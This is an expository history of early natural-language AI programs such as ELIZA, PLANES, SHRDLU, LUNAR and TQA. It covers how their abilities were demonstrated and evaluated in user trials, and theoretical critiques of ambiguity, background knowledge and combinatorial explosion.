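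Another rule made ELIZA respond to the word "mother" by asking the user to say more about their family, even if the user had only said that a prince's mother is the queen. Charniak explains that when ELIZA found no keyword, it gave a reply that would suit almost any input or went back to an earlier keyword.

The psychiatrist role made these replies more convincing. A psychiatrist may well respond to a remark about a queen by asking about the patient's family, because the remark may point to something the patient has not said. Users who expected such a connection supplied it themselves. Winograd concluded that people often read their own understanding into a program.

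Weizenbaum also wrote a second set of rules for ELIZA, which Charniak describes as revealing the program's ignorance. The user gave it formulas for the areas of a circle and a sphere, said that a ball had a radius of 10, and asked for the ball's area. The program asked whether it could assume that a ball is a circle. When the user said no, it suggested a sphere, and when the user agreed, it calculated the area correctly. It still worked by transforming sentences that contained key words. This version solved a problem, which the psychiatrist version never did, but its questions made it obvious that it did not know what a ball was. How much understanding people credited to ELIZA therefore depended heavily on whether the conversation revealed its ignorance.

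ELIZA is a good objection to the last part of Raphael's test, but it does not show that SIR was a similar trick. SIR stored facts and drew conclusions from them, and a user could check those conclusions. However, a short, well-chosen transcript can make the two kinds of program look equally capable.

### Eleven inputs to PLANES

Bobrow and Raphael published some failures, but Harry Tennant, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, found that researchers in the late 1970s rarely did. *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors* (Tennant, 1980) reviews the papers on language from two meetings of the main international AI conference. Only four of the 42 papers from 1977 described any attempt at evaluation beyond a few examples of correctly analysed language. The other 38 gave no example of language that a system had mishandled.

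Tennant checked 38 of the forty papers from 1979, leaving out two that he had written or co-written, and found that 35 did not mention evaluation. Of the other three, one described a program that learned grammar rules and reported a success rate of about 70% of a core grammar. Another described four types of sentence that had caused difficulty for a commercial system called ROBOT. The third described a program that skimmed news stories for their main points and reported that the program understood about 10% of the stories.

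Tennant wrote that the usual paper described a program and then gave about 20 sentences that it had analysed correctly, without mentioning whether they came from the developers or from users. To show what such a list leaves out, he used PLANES, a system at Illinois that answered questions about aircraft flights and maintenance. He gave readers twelve inputs and asked them to guess which PLANES had interpreted correctly. Here are eleven of them, in a different order. "NOR hours" are hours when an aircraft was not operationally ready, and an A7 is a type of aircraft.

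1. What types of aircraft are there?
2. How many hours did plane 3 have of NOR?
3. How many flights did plane 3 perform in May?
4. Let my favorite plane mean plane 7.
5. Give me the NOR hours for plane 3 for March 2 and 3, 1973.
6. How many NOR hours did plane 3 have in June '73?
7. Now I want to talk about A7's.
8. What planes do you know about?
9. How many maintenances were performed between May 1 and 7, 1970?
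10. Give me the NOR hours and number of flights for planes 2, 3, 4.
11. Give me the hours of NOR that it had in June '73.

PLANES got five of the twelve right: numbers 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 in this list.

Some of the failures were trivial. Number 11 failed because the builders had forgotten to include the phrase "hours of NOR", and they could have given number 8 a ready-made reply like the one for number 1. Other failures came from the basic design. In number 2, "hours" and "of NOR" belong together, but PLANES could not join parts of a phrase that other words had separated. It treated almost every input as a question for the database, so it could not handle the change of topic in number 7. It took "perform" to refer to maintenance, which was right for number 9 but wrong for number 3. It could represent the period between two dates but not a list of dates, so it failed on number 5.

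The five successes had all appeared in an earlier paper on PLANES, and Tennant thought they were typical of what the system accepted. But readers of that paper could not have used them to predict what PLANES would do with a new question.

Tennant did not think PLANES was unusual. He cited a test in which the database system LADDER could answer "What is the distance between PECOS and Honolulu", where PECOS is a ship, but not the same question with the two names swapped. He also quoted a check that a researcher named Petrick made on SHRDLU in 1976. Petrick combined constructions from the published dialogue into new sentences, without adding any words or concepts, and asked Winograd which ones the program could process. Winograd, who knew the program better than anyone, thought it could process few of them, though this was his opinion and not the result of running it. His answer suggests that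 the fluency of the dialogue depended a good deal on the choice of sentences.

### What selected successes can establish

A selected success can show that a mechanism exists, as long as readers know how the program produced the answer. STUDENT's answer of 162 is good evidence that a program can turn sentences into equations, because Bobrow showed the steps in between. PLANES answered "What types of aircraft are there?" correctly, but with a canned response, so that success was no evidence that it could interpret questions.

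A list of selected successes, however long, cannot show what share of questions a program can handle, because readers do not know how many the authors tried. Suppose one system handles nine in ten of the questions people ask and another handles one in ten. To collect 20 good examples, the first system's builder would need about 22 attempts on average, and the second's about 200. Their papers could then present equally impressive lists.

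A success rate would help, but Tennant warned that a single figure can hide the most interesting details. It would count the forgotten phrase in PLANES and the inability to represent a list of dates as one failure each, although the builders could fix the first in minutes and the second required changing how the system represented time. The second failure matters far more to someone deciding whether an approach could scale. Examples of failures are therefore useful even without a rate, especially if a paper explains their causes.

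Some researchers did warn readers about their demonstrations. In 1977, Bobrow and others published a conversation with a later program, GUS, and called it "realistic" rather than "real". The conversation had taken place, but the person typing was a researcher who knew what GUS would accept. They wrote that readers could too easily conclude from it that GUS had solved far more problems than it had, and that GUS was never ready for a "completely naive client".

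Leaving out failures could also discourage the work needed to fix them. Tennant quotes a 1976 complaint by the AI researcher Drew McDermott about reports that make a partial program look finished. A student who reads such a report finds that its author "seems to have solved everything already", though the report is the only evidence. Few people want to take up a problem that appears to be solved, even if the original program was only a partial success or a failure. If a student does take it up, McDermott wrote, people will assume they are "merely implementing" someone else's finished design.

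## Theoretical arguments about ambiguity and background knowledge

Tennant's study of PLANES separated faults that a builder could fix in minutes from faults in the design. Sample dialogues rarely show which kind a program would have if it covered a wider subject. Several critics argued on theoretical grounds that widening the subject creates new kinds of difficulty that more words and rules would not remove.

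Some of these arguments count only against knowledge that people write out by hand. Others count against any program that works on explicit statements, even one that learned the statements for itself, and a few would count against every computer. A neural language model runs on a computer but has no hand-written rules of grammar or common sense, so a decisive argument against SHRDLU may or may not apply to it.

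### How quickly structures multiply

English lets people string together prepositional phrases, such as "on the hill" and "with a telescope", and each phrase can describe either the action or something already mentioned. The grammar allows five structures for "I saw the man on the hill with a telescope":

```
1  saw [the man [on the hill]] [with a telescope]
   The man was on the hill, and I looked through a telescope.

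2  saw [the man [on the hill] [with a telescope]]
   The man was on the hill and had a telescope.

3  saw [the man [on the hill [with a telescope]]]
   The man was on the hill that has a telescope on it.

4  saw [the man] [on the hill] [with a telescope]
   I was on the hill, looking through a telescope.

5  saw [the man] [on the hill [with a telescope]]
   I was on the hill that has a telescope on it.
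```

Grammars of this kind do not produce a sixth combination, in which I was on the hill and the man had the telescope. "With a telescope" would have to attach to "the man" across "on the hill", and these grammars do not allow the branches of a tree to cross.

Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, showed that the number of structures follows a well-known mathematical series, the Catalan numbers. The formula is:

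```
C(k) = (2k choose k) / (k + 1)
```

Here "2k choose k" means the number of ways of picking k things out of 2k. When n prepositional phrases follow a verb like "saw" and its object, the number of structures is C(n + 1). In the telescope sentence n is 2, so there are C(3) = 20/4 = 5 structures.

| Prepositional phrases after the object | Structures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 42 |
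| 5 | 132 |

Each extra phrase multiplies the total by a factor that climbs towards four, and ten phrases allow 58,786 structures.

Church and Patil checked the series against EQSP, a parser at MIT, using sentences such as "It was the number of products of products". The phrases in these sentences have no action to describe, so n phrases give C(n) structures instead of C(n + 1). With nine phrases, the parser found 4,862 structures, as the formula predicts. Other ambiguities increase the count further. If a word like "total" could be a noun or a verb, the structures for both cases are added together. If a sentence's subject and predicate are both ambiguous, their counts are multiplied.

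The number of structures is manageable on its own, because many of them share parts and a "chart parser" stores each shared part once. The parser's work therefore grows far more slowly than the number of complete trees. Church and Patil proposed going further and leaving such phrases unattached until the program had a useful reason to choose. But a program that has to answer a question or carry out a command must eventually choose.

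In a micro-world, a program can often choose the right structure by looking up facts, as SHRDLU did with the blue pyramid. Suppose a database lists the position of every man, hill and telescope. If a search finds no man on the hill except the speaker, the program can discard structures 1, 2 and 3. If a second search finds no telescope standing on the hill, it can also discard structure 5, leaving only structure 4.

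Someone reading a newspaper or a novel has no such list to check the sentence against, and usually learns where the man was from the sentence itself. General knowledge can still help. In lecture slides on ambiguity, Mooney contrasts "I ate spaghetti with chopsticks" and "I ate spaghetti with meatballs". Readers give the two sentences different structures because they know what people do with chopsticks and meatballs. As with Wilks's sentence about the soldiers and the women, this knowledge only makes one reading more likely, so a program for open text has to rank readings, as statistical parsers later did.

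The arithmetic is an argument against designs in which a parser lists the possible structures and a later stage removes the wrong ones, not against computers in general. It also does not give neural networks a special advantage, because the sentence is equally ambiguous for any system. Church and Patil remark that people apparently have no difficulty with these constructions.

### The box in the pen

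Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, thought that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible because it required general knowledge. He based his argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) on a very short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy.

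Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen", where the box is a child's toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have different words for the two. Readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

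Bar-Hillel was attacking an idea that had helped start research on machine translation. In a 1949 memorandum, Warren Weaver had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning by examining enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring knowledge to the text. A program that only noticed related words would connect "pen" with "inkstand" and choose the writing tool, which would be right for "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong for "The inkstand was in the pen".

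Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that researchers could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought this would require a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", because people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

This is the weakest part of Bar-Hillel's argument. A program that stores the number eight and can compare numbers has all the facts it needs about the chairs. He conceded that a machine might make such inferences and objected only that nobody had seriously proposed how it would make them as people do. Within four years, Raphael's SIR was deriving facts that no user had typed, though only from a few relations.

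A programmer could also handle the toy box sentence by storing the usual sizes of things and a rule that a container must be bigger than its contents. Bar-Hillel expected any such repair to be arbitrary and to fail on the next example. This repair is not arbitrary, since it would help with many sentences about things inside other things. But it would not help with Winograd's sentence about the dropped bottle of Coke, in which "it" can be the bottle or the table, depending on what the speaker has just asked for.

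A stored fact that bottles break more easily than tables would give the wrong answer when the speaker wants the tool box. Winograd spelled out some of what a listener has to work out when the speaker wants furniture polish:

- When a bottle breaks, the liquid in it spills.
- Spilled Coke can damage the surface of a table, and polish may help.
- It would be silly to polish a table that has just broken.

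Even these steps do not prove the conclusion. The speaker might have broken the table, mended it, and now want polish to hide the marks. Winograd thought a listener could dismiss this possibility because a speaker who meant it would have mentioned the repair. The listener therefore needs to know what speakers would normally mention, as well as facts about furniture. Winograd added that if the speaker began with "I just had the craziest dream", this would undermine almost any judgement of what is plausible.

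Understanding the toy box example requires a stable fact about sizes, which someone could look up if they knew to look for it. In the bottle example, the relevant facts depend on the speaker's purpose, which the sentence does not state. A larger encyclopedia would help with both, but the bottle example also requires a way to find the right entries.

Neither example shows how common the problem is. Bar-Hillel wrote that he had no idea how often such sentences occurred, and that some scientific articles might contain none. He concluded that a machine could not match a qualified translator without a human editor to correct its work. Margaret Masterman, who worked on machine translation in Cambridge, had seen Bar-Hillel's example before its publication in 1960. Masterman (1959) defended the lower goal of "reasonably idiomatic" translation and proposed finding what his difficult sentences had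 in common.

Bar-Hillel warned that a translation program could seem closer to success than it was. He estimated that a twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible combinations of English words. A program that cut these to about eighty would seem nearly finished, but it could still have four words left to resolve, since four words with three possible translations each give 81 combinations. Choosing the right translations for those four may require knowledge of the world. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%.

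This is a good argument against writing the knowledge by hand, because people would have to foresee which facts an unknown text will require. It does not justify the word "imaginable", because Bar-Hillel assumed that somebody would have to put the size of a playpen into the machine. A program could instead learn such sizes from text, provided that the text mentions them or contains enough clues to them.

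### Searching through more facts

Adding knowledge to a program creates another problem, because the number of ways to combine items of knowledge grows explosively as the store grows. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, called this the "combinatorial explosion" and named it as one general cause of AI's disappointments. The British Science Research Council had asked him in 1972 for an outsider's view of the field. His survey opens Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), which badly damaged confidence in AI in Britain.

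Suppose a program must link six rules to reach an answer, and ten rules could apply at each step. There are 10⁶, or one million, possible chains. If a wider subject doubles the number of rules that could apply at each step, there are 20⁶, or 64 million. A computer twice as fast would still take 32 times as long to check them all. Lighthill reported that in automatic theorem proving, this combinatorial explosion had quickly cancelled out the gains from more powerful machines.

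A program needs more facts to choose between readings, as Bar-Hillel's example shows, but each added fact can lengthen the search for the relevant ones. Lighthill noticed that AI programs worked only if their builders had put in a lot of detailed human knowledge about one kind of problem. He thought this was a bad sign for translation programs versatile enough to be worth selling.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He pointed out that "heuristic" in the field usually meant a device for reducing it. Minsky and Papert's 1971 remark about theorem provers supports him.

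McCarthy's point about heuristics is strong. The calculation above assumes that the program tries every chain. If it tried only the two most promising of the twenty rules at each step, the number of chains would fall from 64 million to 64, but it would need a way to pick those two. In SHRDLU's world, Winograd could do much of the picking in advance by writing into each procedure which goals to try. Nobody knew how to write such advice for a subject as broad as ordinary conversation. McCarthy himself thought that finding good ways to represent knowledge was a major unsolved problem.

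esoteric.codes' *lessons from early ai on cognition and reasoning* offers a different explanation of why SHRDLU did not scale: adding new elements soon produced a database too large for the hardware of the time. Winograd's figures give this little support, since the facts about the scene took up only a small part of the program's memory. A list of facts can fit comfortably in memory and still have far too many combinations to search.

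The search argument applies to programs that look for answers by combining explicit statements without good guidance, whether people wrote the statements or the program learned them. A neural language model produces its next word by running the text through the same network whatever the subject, not by searching a list of facts. Learning about playpens therefore doesn't give it more to search through when the text is about telescopes. The number of combinations can still explode if the task itself involves search, as in finding a long proof.

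Lighthill's conclusion was also limited to a period and does not cover what later machines might do. He reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect, in the 20th century, general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Picking the two rules worth trying requires a sense of what is relevant. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had been criticising AI since the 1960s, did not believe anyone could write that sense out as rules. His lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998) uses a children's story from Charniak's later work on language. Penny and Janet are buying presents for Jack's birthday. Janet decides to get a kite, and Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back".

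The word "it" must refer to the new kite, although the last kite mentioned is the one Jack already has. According to Dreyfus, any four-year-old gets this right. A programmer might begin with a "frame", a data structure that holds what normally happens in a familiar situation such as a birthday party. The frame could record that guests bring presents and usually buy them in shops.

It would also help to know that people do not want a second copy of something they own. But this is not really a fact about birthdays, and it isn't clear which frame should contain it. It is also false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies. These exceptions have their own exceptions. A child may already have too many marbles, and one giant cookie may be enough, though someone who loves cookies may want another.

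Dreyfus thought a list of common-sense facts would never end because common sense is mostly skill, or "knowing how". In his view, children who splash and pour water acquire a feel for thousands of typical cases and never need a theory of water. He gave a similar account of experts. A learner driver may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed, a more experienced driver listens to the engine, and an expert simply changes gear. If a programmer asks the expert for rules, the expert can only give the kind that beginners use, so the resulting program performs like a beginner. Dreyfus accepted that programs for diagnosing blood diseases and identifying chemicals had succeeded, but thought this was only because their subjects were narrow enough not to need common sense.

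The kite story shows that one short rule is not enough, but not that every finite set of rules would fail. A four-year-old has a limited brain and only a few years of experience, so whatever enables the child to understand the story must be finite. Dreyfus could answer that a finite skill need not take the form of statements, which is a better argument than one based on the length of the list.

### Papert's reply: an ignorant computer

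Seymour Papert had answered Dreyfus's earliest papers thirty years before that lecture, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). It is an angry draft memo, but some of its arguments are very good.

Dreyfus had written that a word's meaning depends on its context, while the context depends on the meanings of its words. A program would therefore have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert answered that, by the same reasoning, nobody could solve these equations:

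```
x + y = 101
x − y = 99
```

Each unknown depends on the other, but the equations together give x = 100 and y = 1. A program can similarly leave several things undecided and use the constraints to settle them together. This resolves the circularity but does not explain where the constraints come from. An algebra problem states its equations, while the story about Jack leaves most of the relevant information unstated. Papert agreed that resolving ambiguity in speech, vision and text was a serious practical problem, but he complained that Dreyfus had not found out why.

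Papert also questioned what the failures of early programs proved. A chess program might play badly "because it is a computer or because it is an ignorant computer". To find out which, he suggested comparing programs with people who know equally little, such as beginners at chess, and said the computer wins that comparison. Some limits apply to every finite machine, but a project may also fail because researchers lack a theory, money or enough skilled people. Papert thought it perverse to draw conclusions about all computers from small experiments that had taken less programming effort than an ordinary piece of system software.

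The part of the memo most relevant to neural networks is a thought experiment in which a sealed computer sorts cubes into two stacks and observers try to work out its rule. They soon find approximate descriptions in terms of edges and corners, but they may never find an exact one. The program consists of instructions for moving numbers around in memory, none of which mentions edges. An observer who did not know that the box held a computer might conclude that no program could do what it does.

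Papert argued that a computer might be able to follow a rule even if people cannot state it in familiar terms. Neural networks have since become a real example. An engineer can print every number in a language model and still not find a rule about second kites. If such a model understands the story, it does so even though nobody wrote down the exceptions.

The memo also supports a simpler reply to Dreyfus, that the programs didn't have enough facts. Papert believed that intelligence comes from knowledge and from operations on knowledge, so he expected an intelligent system to be large. Minsky, by Dreyfus's account, once thought about 100,000 facts would be enough for common sense, but a generation later he considered AI the hardest problem science had ever taken on.

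If missing facts were the problem, a program should make fewer mistakes as its store of knowledge grew, and new statements should need fewer corrections. If Dreyfus was right, new statements would keep requiring new exceptions. Programs as small as SHRDLU could not test these predictions, but Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down common sense by hand, tested them directly.

### What Dreyfus's argument rules out

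What Dreyfus argued against changed over the years. In an early paper that Papert quotes, he wrote that the digital computer "by definition lacks this ambiguity tolerance", meaning the ability to leave something as vague as the situation allows. If that were true, no program of any kind could do what people do with language.

Hubert Dreyfus later took a narrower position. He and his brother Stuart described two rival ideas of the computer dating from the early 1950s. Some researchers saw it as a system for manipulating symbols, and others as a medium for modelling the brain. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* presents neural networks as the hoped-for new approach after the problem of common sense had gone unsolved for twenty years.

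The early claim excludes neural networks, which normally run on digital computers, but the later one does not. A network that reliably handled stories like the one about the kite would refute the early claim. It would fit the later claim rather well, because it would have learned from many cases instead of following hand-written rules. Dreyfus's children, however, learn about water by handling it, while a language model trained only on text learns from what people have written about water. The failure of hand-written rules does not show whether this difference matters.

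### Language as commitment

Winograd later criticized the approach behind SHRDLU. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Winograd and Flores (1986) drew partly on the speech act theory of the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle. In this theory, people use language to do things, such as making requests and promises, as well as to exchange information.

Suppose a colleague says, "I'll bring the projector on Friday." A program can store this as a statement about where the projector will be. But the colleague has also made a promise, and people will have reason to complain if the projector doesn't arrive. SHRDLU could give a user's request as its reason for acting, but it had no representation of obligations.

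Winograd and Flores also argued that what people understand depends on the concerns and habits they bring to the words. *On understanding computers and cognition*, a summary of their 1987 reply to reviewers, describes how they applied this argument to the reception of their own book. Reviewers gave radically different accounts of it, and Winograd and Flores attributed this to the reviewers' different backgrounds.

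A further argument is that people can express only what the designer's chosen terms allow. Winograd and Flores, in a passage quoted in the course notes *Creativity And Commitment*, wrote that analysing a situation into objects and properties creates "a blindness". SHRDLU, for example, had terms for colour, size, position and support, and the user could add facts about ownership. But a user could not have told the program that a tower looked unsafe, or that a block was a present from a friend.

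The argument about promises may apply to every computer, including one that runs a neural network. If making a promise requires someone others can hold responsible, better programming will not enable a computer to make one. But a system could interpret sentences accurately, translating "pen" correctly and picking the right kite, without being able to promise anything. The argument therefore does not explain why the early programs failed at such tasks.

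The argument about blindness helps explain why early symbolic programs did not scale, and it is mainly an argument against categories that people fix in advance. A neural network forms its own categories during training, so its ability to recognize an unsafe tower depends on whether its training data contain enough about such towers, rather than on whether a designer thought of them.

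## Trials with users who put questions to databases

Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like "The box was in the pen" occurred. Unlike theoretical arguments, a trial can supply that figure if people who did not build the program type in their own questions and someone counts the failures. Systems that answered questions about databases had a better chance of doing well in such trials than most language programs, because their subjects had fixed limits and the facts were already in tables.

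### How LUNAR turned a question into a query

LUNAR answered questions about chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. Woods (1978) reports in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* that it had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 entries. A geologist could ask for the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks without knowing that the table listed aluminium as AL2O3 and those rocks as TYPEAS.

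LUNAR's grammar was an "augmented transition network", a set of diagrams in which arrows connect states. To follow an arrow, the parser has to find what the arrow requires, which may be a single word, such as a determiner, or a whole noun phrase. For a noun phrase, the parser switches to the noun-phrase diagram, works through it and then returns, much as SHRDLU's clause procedure called its noun-group procedure. The network is "augmented" because the arrows can also record information, such as that a noun is plural, and check it later. If the parser gets stuck, it goes back and tries another arrow.

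A second set of rules turned the resulting tree into a query. Woods had worked out this method for an earlier system about airline flights, and Moerdler, in *A Survey of Interfaces to Data Base and Expert Systems*, uses one of its questions to explain LUNAR: "Is AA-57 an American Airlines flight?" Lightly tidied, the query is:

```
(TEST (FOR SOME X / FLIGHT : (EQUAL (OWNER X) AMERICAN) ;
        (EQUAL AA-57 X)))
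```

"Flight" makes the program search the flights, and "American Airlines" limits the search to flights with that owner. "An" becomes FOR SOME, which means one match is enough. The question is yes-or-no, so the query begins with TEST. The program then checks whether any of the remaining flights is AA-57.

### The 1971 demonstration

Woods and his colleagues demonstrated LUNAR at a lunar science conference in Houston in 1971 and invited geologists to ask it questions. It answered 78% of the questions correctly. It failed on another 12% because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in dictionary entries, and on 10% because of real problems in parsing or interpretation. Tennant reports that there were 111 requests, so the percentages represent about 87, 13 and 11 of them.

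This was much better evidence than a sample dialogue. The geologists had received no instructions about wording, and Woods reported that the questions went in exactly as people asked them. But the questions had to be about the contents of the database, and the organisers excluded comparatives, such as "more than", which LUNAR could not yet handle. If they had excluded 40 questions, LUNAR would have answered about 58% of all the questions people asked.

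The geologists also spoke their questions to a typist, who entered them. Tennant noticed that one published request contained the phrase "K / RB RATIOS", and wondered whether LUNAR would have accepted "potassium rubidium ratios" or "K-RB ratios". None of the 22 published requests used a pronoun to refer to an earlier request, though people often do this when they ask a series of questions at a terminal.

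Tennant distinguished linguistic coverage, the wordings a system accepts, from conceptual coverage, the things users can ask it about. The demonstration mainly tested linguistic coverage. Moerdler adds that LUNAR did less well with non-geologists, because they tended to ask about things outside the database. Woods acknowledged that LUNAR was "never fully put to the test of real operational use".

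### Fourteen student pilots and PLANES

Deciding how much to teach users before a trial is difficult. In 1978, Miller, Hershman and Kelly tested LADDER, the naval database system, on people who had taken part in search and rescue operations. The users received a briefing packet and 90 minutes of training, which included more than 200 examples of acceptable queries. The experimenters explained that LADDER was certain to do badly without training. They also left out the results of two users who had made little or no progress. Tennant objected to both decisions. He argued that the users already knew English, so the trial should have tested how well LADDER handled their English instead of how well they could learn the English it accepted.

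For his own trial of PLANES, the system for aircraft records, Tennant recruited 14 students, all pilots, who were about to qualify in aircraft maintenance. He told them what kind of data the system held but not how to phrase a question. He gave each student seven problems, presented as blank tables and graphs to avoid suggesting any particular wording.

The students typed 429 inputs. Tennant set aside 27 that ran into faults unrelated to language, such as files that would not close. The other 402 came out as follows:

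| Result | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Processed properly | 68.4% | 275 |
| Processed improperly | 29.1% | 117 |
| Not interpreted | 2.5% | 10 |

When PLANES failed, it usually gave an inappropriate response instead of reporting that it could not interpret the question. Someone who asked for the time taken for flight between two dates in 1973 got the current time of day, because PLANES had matched the opening words to a stock question and ignored the rest. Users usually noticed these errors. Wrong answers accounted for less than 10% of the marks they lost on the problems. They lost most of the other marks because they ran out of time or knew they had failed to get the data.

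Many failures occurred because PLANES picked out phrases such as a date or a type of aircraft and interpreted each one separately, without working out the structure of the whole sentence. It always took "hours" by itself to mean flight hours. This was right for "How many hours did plane 3 fly in August?" but wrong for "How many hours was plane 3 NOR in August?", where "hours" meant time out of service. PLANES also could not handle negation, and it ignored the word "each", so it could return one total when the user wanted a figure for every plane.

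The success rate varied from 39.1% for one user to 89.4% for another, but across all the users Tennant found no clear relation between the share of inputs PLANES understood and the score on the problems. One problem, for example, asked for a plane's NOR hours in each month of 1973. Some users typed the same question twelve times, changing the month, which counted as twelve successes. Others asked for the whole year in one question. Those who got it in one or two attempts had used the system more efficiently, but their overall success rates were about 20% lower.

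The 68.4% is also favourable to PLANES, because Tennant chose problems that it could handle. In preliminary trials, he had used problems written by people who knew about aircraft records but had never used PLANES, and success rates were very low. One early problem needed data for two consecutive days. Most people typed the days as a list, which PLANES could not represent, and spent so long trying other wordings that Tennant avoided such dates in the main trial.

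Whether an approach can scale depends partly on whether new users keep exposing new kinds of failure. Tennant counted an error as new only if no earlier user had run into one with the same cause. If PLANES had been close to covering its subject, the later users should have produced few new errors. The counts of new errors varied too much to show a decline over 14 users, and Tennant suspected that new users would keep bringing new quirks.

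He also gave a second group of users the harder task of finding out why aircraft had spent 25% more time out of service in 1971 than in other years. These users typed their questions to a researcher, who looked up the answers. They asked what a code on the screen meant, whether certain information was available, and whether they could see some data again. PLANES would have failed on most of these questions. The users knew that a person was replying, which may have encouraged them to converse more freely. Still, Tennant concluded from tests of two systems that builders needed to extend their systems' conceptual coverage to meet users' needs and expectations (*Experience with the Evaluation of Natural Language Question Answerers*, 1979).

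### A year in a planning office

In late 1977, IBM installed its Transformational Question Answering system, TQA, in the planning department of White Plains, New York, with a database of about 10,000 parcels of land. The department used TQA for its own work, whereas the PLANES users were solving problems that Tennant had set. Damerau's *Operating Statistics for The Transformational Question Answering System* gives figures for the whole of 1978.

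The planners had good reason to want TQA, because the city's computing centre had to write a special program for any unusual question, which took so long that they seldom asked. During the petrol shortage of 1974, staff had searched the land records by hand to find every petrol station, so that police could go there and direct traffic. TQA could answer "Where are the gas stations in traffic zone 579?" by finding the parcels with that zone number and the land-use code for petrol stations, and listing their addresses.

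Users entered 788 queries into TQA during the year, and it completed 513 (65.1%). It failed to parse 18.7%, and 15.1% contained a word outside its vocabulary. These categories overlap with others in Damerau's count, partly because a user could replace an unknown word and continue.

Damerau warned against basing strong claims on the success rate. His team changed TQA throughout the year to make failed queries work, and users sometimes telephoned the developers to ask how to word a query. The queries counted as "completed" included those to which TQA replied that there was nothing in the database. These replies were usually correct but sometimes resulted from a misreading. One member of the department also asked most of the questions, and the planners avoided constructions they knew TQA could not handle. The 65.1% therefore measures how TQA performed while the system and its regular users were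 adapting to each other.

When Damerau's team reran the failed sentences on the May 1979 version, a little over 60% of them worked. Many failures were therefore repairable, but the developers had seen those sentences, so the rerun does not show how the new version would have done on fresh ones. Damerau saw no trend over the year in any measure except the amount of use, even though repairs continued. Parsing failures also rose with a change of users, from about 8% of queries in April to 25% in June, when student interns had begun to explore TQA.

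Use of TQA fell from 180 queries in March to 8 in December. Damerau attributed this to an office renovation and a new director who had given most of the planning work to outside consultants. That is plausible, so the decline is not good evidence that the planners had given up on TQA. They spoke well of it to the developers, and the fire department used it to list tall buildings. A typical query took about three minutes on a busy shared computer, so a planner might find a single fact more quickly in the printed records. TQA was more useful for totals and averages over many parcels, which the printed records could not easily provide.

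### English against a query language

The White Plains planners compared TQA with hand searches and a slow computing centre. A harder comparison is with a formal query language, which people have to learn but which follows exact rules. *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval* (Jarke, Turner and colleagues, 1983) compared an English system called NLS with SQL, still the standard database language, at New York University's business school. NLS had a grammar of about 800 rules. Both were used on the same records of the school's graduates and their donations.

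Eight paid participants, most with little computing experience, answered real requests from deans and fund-raising staff. Four began with NLS, the English system, and four with SQL, and they switched after about six weeks. All were trained in both. The NLS training concentrated on the restrictions of its English and how to work around them.

Altogether, the participants worked on 87 tasks and submitted 1,081 queries:

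| | English (NLS) | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially correct solution | 17.1% | 44.2% |
| Partial solution | 34.2% | 23.3% |
| No solution | 48.7% | 32.5% |
| Average queries per task | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Average time per task | 120 minutes | 108 minutes |

Some requests could not be answered fully in one language or the other, more often in English. But when Jarke and colleagues counted only the fully solvable tasks, participants still solved 23.6% in English and 52.4% in SQL, so missing functions in NLS did not fully explain the lower rate in English.

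The English that NLS accepted was not always ordinary English. One task was to list graduates in California whose surnames began with S. The model solution in NLS ended "whose last name is like S%", and the SQL solution ended "lastname like 's%'". The English version was shorter overall but no easier to guess, because in both languages the user had to know that "like" and a percentage sign matched the beginning of a name.

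In English, the share of correct solutions rose from 4.8% in the first half of the study to 30.0% in the second. Practice with English may not explain the rise, since the requests became easier and the people using English in the second half had already spent weeks answering similar requests in SQL. With only eight participants and one prototype, the study cannot show that English is generally worse than SQL for querying databases, but it does show that an English interface did not automatically make a database easier to use. An earlier test on paper had found no significant difference between the two languages, so the gap appeared only when people had to get real answers from a working system.

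### The cost of guessing the limits

These trials give rough measures of habitability. An expert could have solved Tennant's seven problems with eight questions. His users asked 28 on average and solved five. At New York University, the researchers judged that an average English task needed 4.4 queries, but participants submitted 15.6. In both trials, users typed about three and a half times as many questions as they should have needed. SQL users submitted about three times as many as they needed, so using English did little to reduce trial and error.

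Part of the problem was that users misjudged a system's limits. The PLANES users who asked for monthly figures retyped the entire question for each month, although PLANES would have accepted just "Feb" and "Mar" after the first question. At White Plains, people tended to copy whatever TQA had printed on the screen. TQA's internal name for petrol stations was GAS_STATION, and users who saw this sometimes typed "Gas Station" with capital letters. TQA then looked for land belonging to an owner called Gas Station.

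Even one missing phrase could make a system useless to someone. Tennant had earlier built a program called the Automatic Advisor, which answered questions about engineering courses. One user kept asking which courses "deal with" a subject, even though the program did not recognize the phrase and repeatedly asked him to reword his question. Adding the phrase was easy, but it exposed another gap. When someone asked how many courses deal with computers, the program found only the one course that listed the word "computers" among its topics. It missed another 15 or 20 on subjects such as computer graphics, because nobody had programmed it to count those subjects as being about computers. A sample dialogue written by the program's builder would probably not have revealed either gap.

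### Moving to another database

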